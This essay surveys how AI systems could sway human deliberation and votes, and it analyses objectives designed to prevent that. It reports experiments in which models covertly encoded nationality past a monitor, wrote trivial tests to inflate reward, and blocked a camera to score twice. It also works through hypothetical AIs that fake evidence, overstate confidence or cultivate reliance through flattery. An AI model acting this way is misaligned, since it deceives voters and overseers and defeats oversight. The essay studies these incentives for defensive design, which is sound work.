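*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) describes a simulated mediator whose objective is closer to what such a cut would leave. The mediator writes statements on legislative projects for AI agents that play lawmakers. In each round, the agents' verdicts are converted into ratings from 1 to 5 of how well each candidate statement represents them, and the statement with the highest average wins. The lawmakers' positions stay fixed, so the mediator can improve its score only by describing those positions better. This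 would be useful to a council that wanted a fair summary of what residents think, but it leaves out how people change their minds for good reasons during deliberation.

The cut would also remove the reward for getting people to say useful things. The mediator could still use people's critiques when it revises its statement. But when it writes the first draft, the objective holds the critiques at what they would have been after some default draft. So the mediator gains nothing from a draft that brings out a better objection, even though the critiques made the revised statements more popular.

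If the designers also exclude the endorsements from the objective, every statement scores the same, so a mediator that saves effort will submit a blank one.

### Is endorsement worth keeping?

This would be a smaller loss if endorsement were a poor measure of deliberation, and several later papers argue that it is. *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) objects that high rankings show that people like a statement, whereas successful deliberation should improve their understanding. A high ranking may mean that people's views have converged, or only that the machine found acceptable enough wording. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's argument that optimizing for consensus may conflict with Habermas's own theory, in which consensus is not the goal of deliberation.

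The machine's developers acknowledge some limits of this kind. Their original paper notes that the machine cannot check facts, so it may produce an ill-informed statement if participants' opinions are ill-informed. The follow-up adds that in much larger groups, aiming for endorsement could produce short, bland statements.

*Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to worry about satisfaction as a target. The researchers had groups of three discuss how to divide real money among charities, with $7,200 at stake in total. In the larger of two studies, with 675 people, each group held three five-minute discussions: one without a facilitator, one with an AI that summarised, and one with an AI that followed a list of principles for good discussion.

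People preferred having a facilitator, often because they felt it included everyone. The facilitators did not make participation more equal or significantly increase consensus, though most groups already agreed so closely that there was little room for improvement. They did change where the money went. The Global Fund for Women received 5.5 percentage points less under the principles-based facilitator than with no facilitator, and 3.8 points less under the summarising one. Parisi and colleagues suggest that the facilitators gave unusual proposals more weight by repeating them, but they treat this part of the analysis as exploratory.

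A path-specific objective would not have prevented the shift, because the facilitators had nothing to gain from any particular charity. It could also lead designers to choose a worse target. If they excluded the AI's effects on the allocation and the discussion but still rewarded it when people said they liked having it there, they would be rewarding the measure that improved even though consensus and equal participation did not.

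Some newer systems move even more of the deliberation to the AI. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that mediators like the Habermas Machine still need people to read, write and come back as the discussion develops, and proposes AI representatives that deliberate on their behalf. An objective that ignored the AI's influence on deliberation would then ignore everything these representatives are meant to do.

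### What the method is for

Farquhar and colleagues have a reasonable answer to much of this, because they designed the method for settings where rewards are hard to specify for one part of the world and easy for another. A recommender's designers may not know which preferences users ought to have, but they might know exactly how much to penalize the system for the bandwidth it uses. The town is in a similar position when the AI builds the park or the road, since good construction is easy to score and the vote is hard to score.

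They also deny that a low score counts against the method. In the barging experiment, the path-specific agent earns 1 point, while an ordinary agent earns 10 by pushing someone into a river. They write that the lower score "is not a mistake", because the reward function leaves out some of what the designers care about.

That reply is less convincing for the flood defences, where the missing points represent a defence that works. But the ordinary score is incomplete there too, because it measures only whether the town picks the right defence, not how the AI persuaded it. Suppose a faked photograph of children stranded in a flooded school would raise the chance of a correct choice to 0.95, with the same 0.05 deduction from the score as an accurate report. The ordinary AI would score 0.9 with the photograph and 0.85 with the report, so it would publish the photograph. A path-specific objective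 removes the AI's reason to fake the photograph, but also its reason to write the report.

Carroll and colleagues make a similar criticism of the method in general. They group it with objectives that judge an AI by how people's preferences would have developed without it, and say that this gives up on the AI helping people develop better preferences than they otherwise would. They note that beneficial influence may be the main reason to have a tutor or a therapy chatbot at all. In their comparison, a stricter objective that forbids any change to how preferences would have developed made doing nothing the only best policy in most of their examples.

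Designers therefore have to sort the AI's tasks before choosing an objective. A town could reasonably use a path-specific objective for an AI that builds what the voters chose, and accept a lower score in exchange for the AI having no incentive to sway them. If the same AI also has to brief the voters, the objective will reward it for building well but give it no reason to brief them. The briefing would need its own score, perhaps for accuracy, or a separate system to write it.

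## Objectives that allow some influence on the vote

The designers can reward a briefing without giving the AI a stake in the vote by grading it against facts that come out later. For the flood defences, they could ask the AI how likely it is that the wall is the defence that works, and grade the answer once the town knows.

The grading rule has to be chosen with care. If the AI simply earned the probability it had given to the right answer, an AI that was 80% sure of the wall would earn 0.68 on average by saying so and 0.8 by claiming to be certain. A proper scoring rule is one under which the honest probability earns the highest expected score. One example is the Brier score, which *Constructive Alignment* suggests for measuring errors in people's forecasts. One version subtracts from 1 the squared gap between the stated probability and the truth, which counts as 1 if the wall works and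 0 if it doesn't. An AI that believes the probability is q and states p then expects

1 − q(1 − q) − (p − q)².

Only the last term depends on what the AI states, and it is zero when the AI is honest. An AI that is 80% sure expects 0.84 if it says 80%, 0.8 if it says 100% and 0.75 if it says 50%.

This score also rewards finding out. As before, calculating which defence works lowers the AI's score by 0.05 and inventing an answer lowers it by 0.01. If the designers treat silence as an answer of 50%, the scores are:

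| What the AI does | Accuracy score, less effort | Real chance of a correct choice |
|---|---|---|
| Calculates and reports the answer | 0.95 | 0.9 |
| Says nothing | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Invents a confident answer | 0.49 | 0.5 |

The AI therefore does the calculations, which it had no reason to do under the path-specific objective. But it has no reason to publish the faked photograph of the flooded school, because it gets no reward for swaying the voters.

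The AI's score is independent of the vote only if the town learns the answer however it votes. That is true of the flood defences, because only one defence works and the first serious flood tests whichever one the town built. But a town that chooses a park over a road never learns how much traffic the road would have carried. If the designers grade only the forecasts about the winning project, the AI gains when the town picks the project it can predict better. With 95% confidence in its traffic forecast and 60% in its forecast of park visitors, it expects a score of about 0.95 if the road wins and 0.76 if the park wins, so it again has an incentive to favour the road. The designers would do better to ask about things the town will learn either way, such as the state of the soil or the price of the land. They should not grade forecasts of the vote itself, since the AI could then gain by making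 its forecast come true.

Accurate statements can still steer voters if the AI chooses which ones to make. Suppose it picks three of six possible statements for a leaflet. It is 95% sure of the three about traffic and 70% sure of the three about how people would use the park. Each traffic statement scores about 0.95 and each park statement 0.79, so the leaflet covers only traffic. The AI favours the road as a side effect of traffic being easier to predict, even though it has nothing to gain from a road.

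A fixed list of questions, agreed by both sides before the AI starts work, would prevent this kind of selection. But someone has to choose the questions, and deciding what voters should know is a large part of a campaign. The AI would also have no reason to mention anything nobody thought to ask about, such as the mud on the plot every winter.

### Separate systems with separate scores

The town still needs something to build the defence or the park. It could use two systems: an informer, which earns points only for accuracy, and a builder, which works under a path-specific objective with the vote held fixed.

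Besides keeping the incentives apart, this division lets the designers base the builder's assumed vote on the report, because the builder doesn't write it. When one AI does both jobs, the assumed vote cannot depend on its report. Suppose the builder has to order materials for the flood defence before polling day, and the right order is worth 3 points. Without a report, it assumes that each defence has a 0.5 chance of winning and expects 1.5 points. After a report in favour of the wall, it can assume a 0.9 chance for the wall, order materials for it and expect 2.7 points.

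The benefit depends on keeping the two scores separate. If both systems earn the total, the informer gains from a predictable vote, whichever defence wins, so it can score more by claiming certainty it doesn't have. Suppose nobody can find out which defence works. An informer that honestly reports 50% scores 0.75 for accuracy and the builder scores 1.5, for a total of 2.25. An informer that confidently names a defence at random averages only 0.5 for accuracy, but its report makes the vote predictable, which raises the total to 3.2.

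Giving accuracy more weight reduces this problem without removing it. In the park and road example, the informer gets 4 more points for a road. Suppose that overstating the probability it gives for the road's time savings by a small amount e raises the road's chance of winning by e/2. The informer then gains 2e through the vote and loses w·e² in accuracy, where w is the weight on accuracy, so it scores highest when it overstates the probability by 1/w. With a weight of 10, it reports 70% when it believes 60%. A weight of 100 reduces the exaggeration to one percentage point, which might still matter in a close vote.

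In an experiment in *MONA*, a trained system behaved in a similar way. Gemini 1.5 Flash, an older language model, had to rewrite loan applications without the applicant's nationality, and a monitor penalized any mention of it. In the invented data, nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. In one version, a second model made the loan decision from the rewritten text, and the rewriting model was rewarded based on the outcome. The rewriting model learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries, and the second model's decisions came to depend on it. The second model's weights were fixed, so the two models did not need to develop a code together.

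Like the model that made the loan decisions, voters base their decisions on a summary that something else wrote. Putting the informer and the builder on different computers, or buying them from different companies, would not help if the informer's score still depended on how voters acted on its report. A supplier can also bring back a shared score unintentionally by trying several pairs of systems and keeping the pair that finishes the most projects, because this selects informers partly for their effect on votes.

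### Approval before the outcome

Accuracy scores need facts, and no later fact settles whether a briefing was fair. Someone has to judge that, and the method in *MONA* offers a way to use such judgements without rewarding the AI for what happens next. At each step, the agent learns to maximize

reward for this step + approval for this step.

The overseer estimates how useful the step will be later, without seeing its consequences. The agent can still learn to do things that help in the long run, but only if the overseer can see why they would help.

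*MONA* compares this with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, using the same rewards for both and changing only whether earlier steps get credit for later rewards.

- In the first, a language model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The ordinary agent learned to write correct but trivial tests. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on better tests that it had not seen. The agent trained with MONA had a lower measured reward and wrote better code.
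- The second was the loan task, with one model doing both the rewriting and the deciding. The ordinary agent described a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and an English applicant's identical finances with suspicion. The MONA agent did not use nationality, and it decided about as well as anyone could without it.
- In the third, an agent in a small grid world earned a point for pushing a box into a hole, and a camera ended the task when it saw a box go in. The ordinary agent used one box to block the camera's view and then scored with both. The MONA agent pushed in one box and stopped.

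The researchers also used the grid world to test the effect of poor judgement by the overseer. When they added noise to the approval, the agent had to plan further ahead to finish the task, but if it planned too far ahead, it went back to the trick with the camera. Even with a lot of noise, they could still find a planning horizon that worked.

For the flood defences, the overseer could be the council's river engineer, who reads each report before the voters do. Suppose she gives a report 0.9 points if it looks sound and nothing if she can tell that the AI made it up. A calculated report then scores 0.85 after the deduction for effort, and an invented one scores 0.89 if she misses it. She has to catch only about one invented report in twenty for calculated reports to score higher on average. Unlike the shield, this doesn't require her to know which defence works, but she does need to follow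 the argument. The paper compares this limit to Move 37, a move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts at first took for a mistake. An AI with an equally surprising and correct plan for the river would get no approval for it.

One-step training also leaves the AI with an incentive to influence the engineer's approval of its current step, so the method can't prevent flattery or a misleading argument that works in a single message. It leaves the designers with the smaller problem of making sure that one person can judge one report.

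They also have to ask her the right question. If she perfectly forecast the AI's ordinary score in the vote on the park and the road, she would rate the slanted briefing above the neutral one, and the AI would learn to slant one step at a time. *MONA* describes the same danger with prediction markets, where traders might notice the hidden nationality in a loan summary and bet on a high reward without telling anyone about the problem. In the safest approval method it lists, the overseer judges whether a step would help them finish the task in their own way. In the least safe, the overseer waits for the real outcome before rating the step, which amounts to ordinary reinforcement learning. A town that rated its briefings after polling day would be using something close to the least safe method.

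Choosing who should approve a briefing is harder if the town wants its voters to be the overseer. They could rate the briefing before the vote, but it would already have influenced them, and those it persuaded may rate it highly for that reason. The Habermas Machine's training had a similar weakness.

Voters could instead approve the rules for briefings, rather than the briefing itself. Before anyone proposes a park or a road, the town could vote on how much space each side gets, which sources count and which questions a briefing has to answer. A panel of residents drawn by lot would then check each draft against those rules. The AI would still gain by winning over the panel, and it would need to persuade only 16 of 30 people instead of 501 of 1,001. But the panel would judge only whether the draft follows the rules, which is a narrower question than whether a road is a good idea. Nobody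 appears to have tested this with a MONA agent.

### Limits on how far people move

A different approach is to let the AI influence people, but only so much. *Constructive Alignment* proposes an influence budget, though without any experiments. It compares people's average preferences under the AI with their average preferences under some baseline, which could be very little intervention or, for a teaching system, a human tutor. The differences have to satisfy two limits:

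- added up over time, they must not exceed a budget B
- at any single step, they must not exceed a smaller limit, δ_max.

Suppose the wall is the defence that works, and the designers measure influence by the change in the wall's chance of winning. An accurate report and a false one each change it by 0.4, so if the limit B is 0.2, the AI is not allowed to publish either. An AI that scores points for a correct choice would do best with a deliberately vague report that raises the chance from 0.5 to 0.7.

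Another weakness of the formula is that it averages the preferences before comparing them. If the wall and the basin are equally likely to be the right choice, an AI that always tells the truth gives the wall a 0.9 chance half the time and a 0.1 chance the other half. The average is 0.5, the same as with no report, so the measured influence is zero, as it is for an AI that always lies. As with the swapped ballot question, the results can all change while the odds stay the same. To detect this influence, the designers would have to compare preferences case by case, which brings back the problem of working out how the same town would have voted otherwise.

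*Constructive Alignment* has a separate rule that the AI must not be expected to increase the factual error in any belief that shapes people's preferences. This allows the accurate report and forbids the false one. It also forbids the faked photograph, which may lead residents to the right defence but gives them a false belief about the school. However, the rule permits a leaflet of true facts about traffic. Applying it also requires someone to measure what residents believe and know what is true.

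Even if influence could be measured well, it would be hard to set a budget for it in a vote. The 506–495 result flips if six people change sides. Almost any useful briefing would need a budget large enough to change that result.

### Whose preferences should judge the change?

A budget limits the amount of change, whether or not the change is good. Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives that use different criteria for whether a change in preferences is good. They studied individuals but suggest that the same mathematics could describe a group whose collective preferences change.

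The examples include Bob, a sceptic whom an AI can turn into a conspiracy theorist, and Derek, who longs to be a poet but would be unhappy as one. A third person enjoys clickbait at first and then loses trust in the system that recommends it. The table gives the best policy under each objective when Bob starts as a sceptic.

| Objective | Preferences that judge each step | Bob | Derek | Clickbait reader |
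|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | the person's at that moment | convert him | leave him alone | news until the last step |
| Final | the person's at the end | convert him | push him into poetry | news |
| Initial | the person's at the start | leave him alone | push him into poetry | clickbait |
| Natural shifts | those the person would have had without the AI | leave him alone | push him into poetry | clickbait |
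| Constrained real-time | the person's at that moment, with no influence on them allowed | leave him alone | leave him alone | news |
| Myopic | the person's now, looking one step ahead | leave him alone | push him into poetry | clickbait at first |
| Privileged | a set that the designers choose | depends on the choice | depends on the choice | depends on the choice |
| ParetoUD | all the person's possible preferences, each with a veto | leave him alone | leave him alone | news |

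The numbers for Bob are easy to check. As a sceptic, he gives the AI 10 points for each step at which it leaves him alone and −100 if it shows him conspiracies. As a believer, he gives 100 for conspiracies and −100 for being left alone. Over two steps, leaving him alone earns 20 under the real-time objective and converting him earns 0. Over three steps, the totals are 30 and 100, so conversion pays from the third step onwards. (One of the paper's appendix tables has it paying from the second, which doesn't fit these numbers.)

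Path-specific objectives belong in the same category as natural shifts. They do well in Bob's case, but in the other two the AI still changes the person for the worse, because preferences the AI has not influenced can favour an action with bad side effects. A town that has always wanted a riverside theatre might be equally unhappy once it had one, but an AI scored on the opinions it had not influenced would still build it.

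Carroll and colleagues propose ParetoUD, which allows beneficial influence without asking the designers to choose the right preferences. A policy is allowed only if it is at least as good as doing nothing by every set of preferences the person might come to have. The AI then picks an allowed policy for which any alternative that is better by some of these sets of preferences is worse by others.

This could work well for the flood defences if the designers treat each resident's preferences as one of the judges. Everyone wants a defence that works, so everyone prefers an accurate report to silence, and nobody prefers a false one. This assumes that learning which defence works changes people's beliefs but not their preferences. Carroll and colleagues think it is reasonable to separate the two, but point out that current methods for learning preferences mix them. The faked photograph would also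 pass, and would beat the report, unless residents also had preferences about being deceived.

Under this rule, a single person can stop the AI from reporting. If the basin is the right choice but one farmer would lose a field to it, he would rather the AI said nothing, and he can veto the report. In the vote on the park and the road, the rule blocks the slanted briefing, as the town would want, but it also blocks the neutral briefing, because that briefing helps the park and so leaves the road's supporters worse off than silence would. Most public questions divide people in this way, so the rule would rarely let an AI say anything about them.

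### An adviser that people come to rely on

People who use the same adviser for years may stop checking what it tells them. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models how an AI that can only give advice might gain from encouraging this. In each round, a person follows the advice with probability ε and otherwise does what they would have done anyway. Their reliance on the adviser then changes:

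next ε = (1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε)

Here δ is how fast reliance fades, and η is how strongly the adviser's message builds it. A plain answer has an η of zero. The adviser can instead send a message that cultivates reliance, perhaps through flattery, but is slightly less useful and lowers the person's approval by c in that round. People who rely on the adviser rate it higher, by α for each unit of ε, so cultivating reliance raises approval in every later round.

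In Oberman's main example, α is 1, c is 0.1, η is 0.01 and reliance doesn't fade. The adviser values each round at 95% of the one before. A cultivating message in the first round raises ε by 0.01, which returns 0.01 × (0.95 + 0.95² + …) over the remaining rounds. The total return is 0.097 if the relationship lasts 15 rounds and 0.102 if it lasts 16. Since the message costs 0.1, the best policy is never to cultivate in a 15-round relationship, but to do so in a 16-round one. An adviser could therefore pass tests on short conversations and still cultivate in long ones.

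Two of the methods already described would remove this incentive. An AI rewarded only for accuracy gains nothing from approval, so α is zero. An AI trained one step at a time puts no value on later rounds, so cultivation is never worthwhile. Reliance could still grow under either method because the advice was usually good.

Oberman also examines two safeguards that work from outside the conversation. The first is a cap that keeps ε below some level whatever the adviser does. It limits the person's loss, relative to what they could secure by their own choices, to the cap divided by (1 − γ)², where γ is the value of each round relative to the one before. When γ is 0.95, this general limit is informative only for caps below 5%, because at 5% it equals everything the person could have. The adviser still has a reason to cultivate reliance up to the permitted level, and the cap doesn't undo harm.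 If the adviser keeps recommending an irreversible mistake and the person has a 10% chance of following the advice in each round, they have an 88% chance of making the mistake within 20 rounds.

The second safeguard is a reset, which returns reliance to its starting level after a fixed number of rounds. In the example, resetting reliance every 15 rounds removes the adviser's incentive to cultivate it. Resets don't limit how much reliance can build up between them if the adviser cultivates it anyway, and they don't reverse decisions the person has already made. The exact threshold also assumes that reliance goes back to zero.

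Oberman's model covers one person, so any conclusion about an electorate is an inference. For an individual, the loss is at most proportional to reliance, but in a majority vote, a little reliance can change the outcome. If the AI recommends the road, 20 of the town's 1,001 voters do whatever it recommends, and those 20 would otherwise have split like everyone else, about ten park voters switch to the road. That turns the park's 506–495 win into a 505–496 win for the road. A 2% cap on reliance would therefore let the AI decide this vote, even though it would look strict for any one person.

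Resets would also be harder to carry out. The town can erase the AI's memory after each election, but that doesn't erase the residents' habit of trusting it. Residents who ask the same AI about recipes and train times could reach 16 rounds within a week, long before anyone calls a vote.

In the model, a person either obeys the advice or ignores it, and never uses it to form their own plan, as a good briefing should help them do. A resident who reads the flood report, checks the figures and then votes for the wall is using the AI's advice without deferring to it, so a cap on deference need not stop the report from being useful. But Oberman notes that people's unaided judgement may also weaken with disuse, which neither a cap nor a reset would repair. The town would have to hold some votes without the AI's help to find out whether this was happening.
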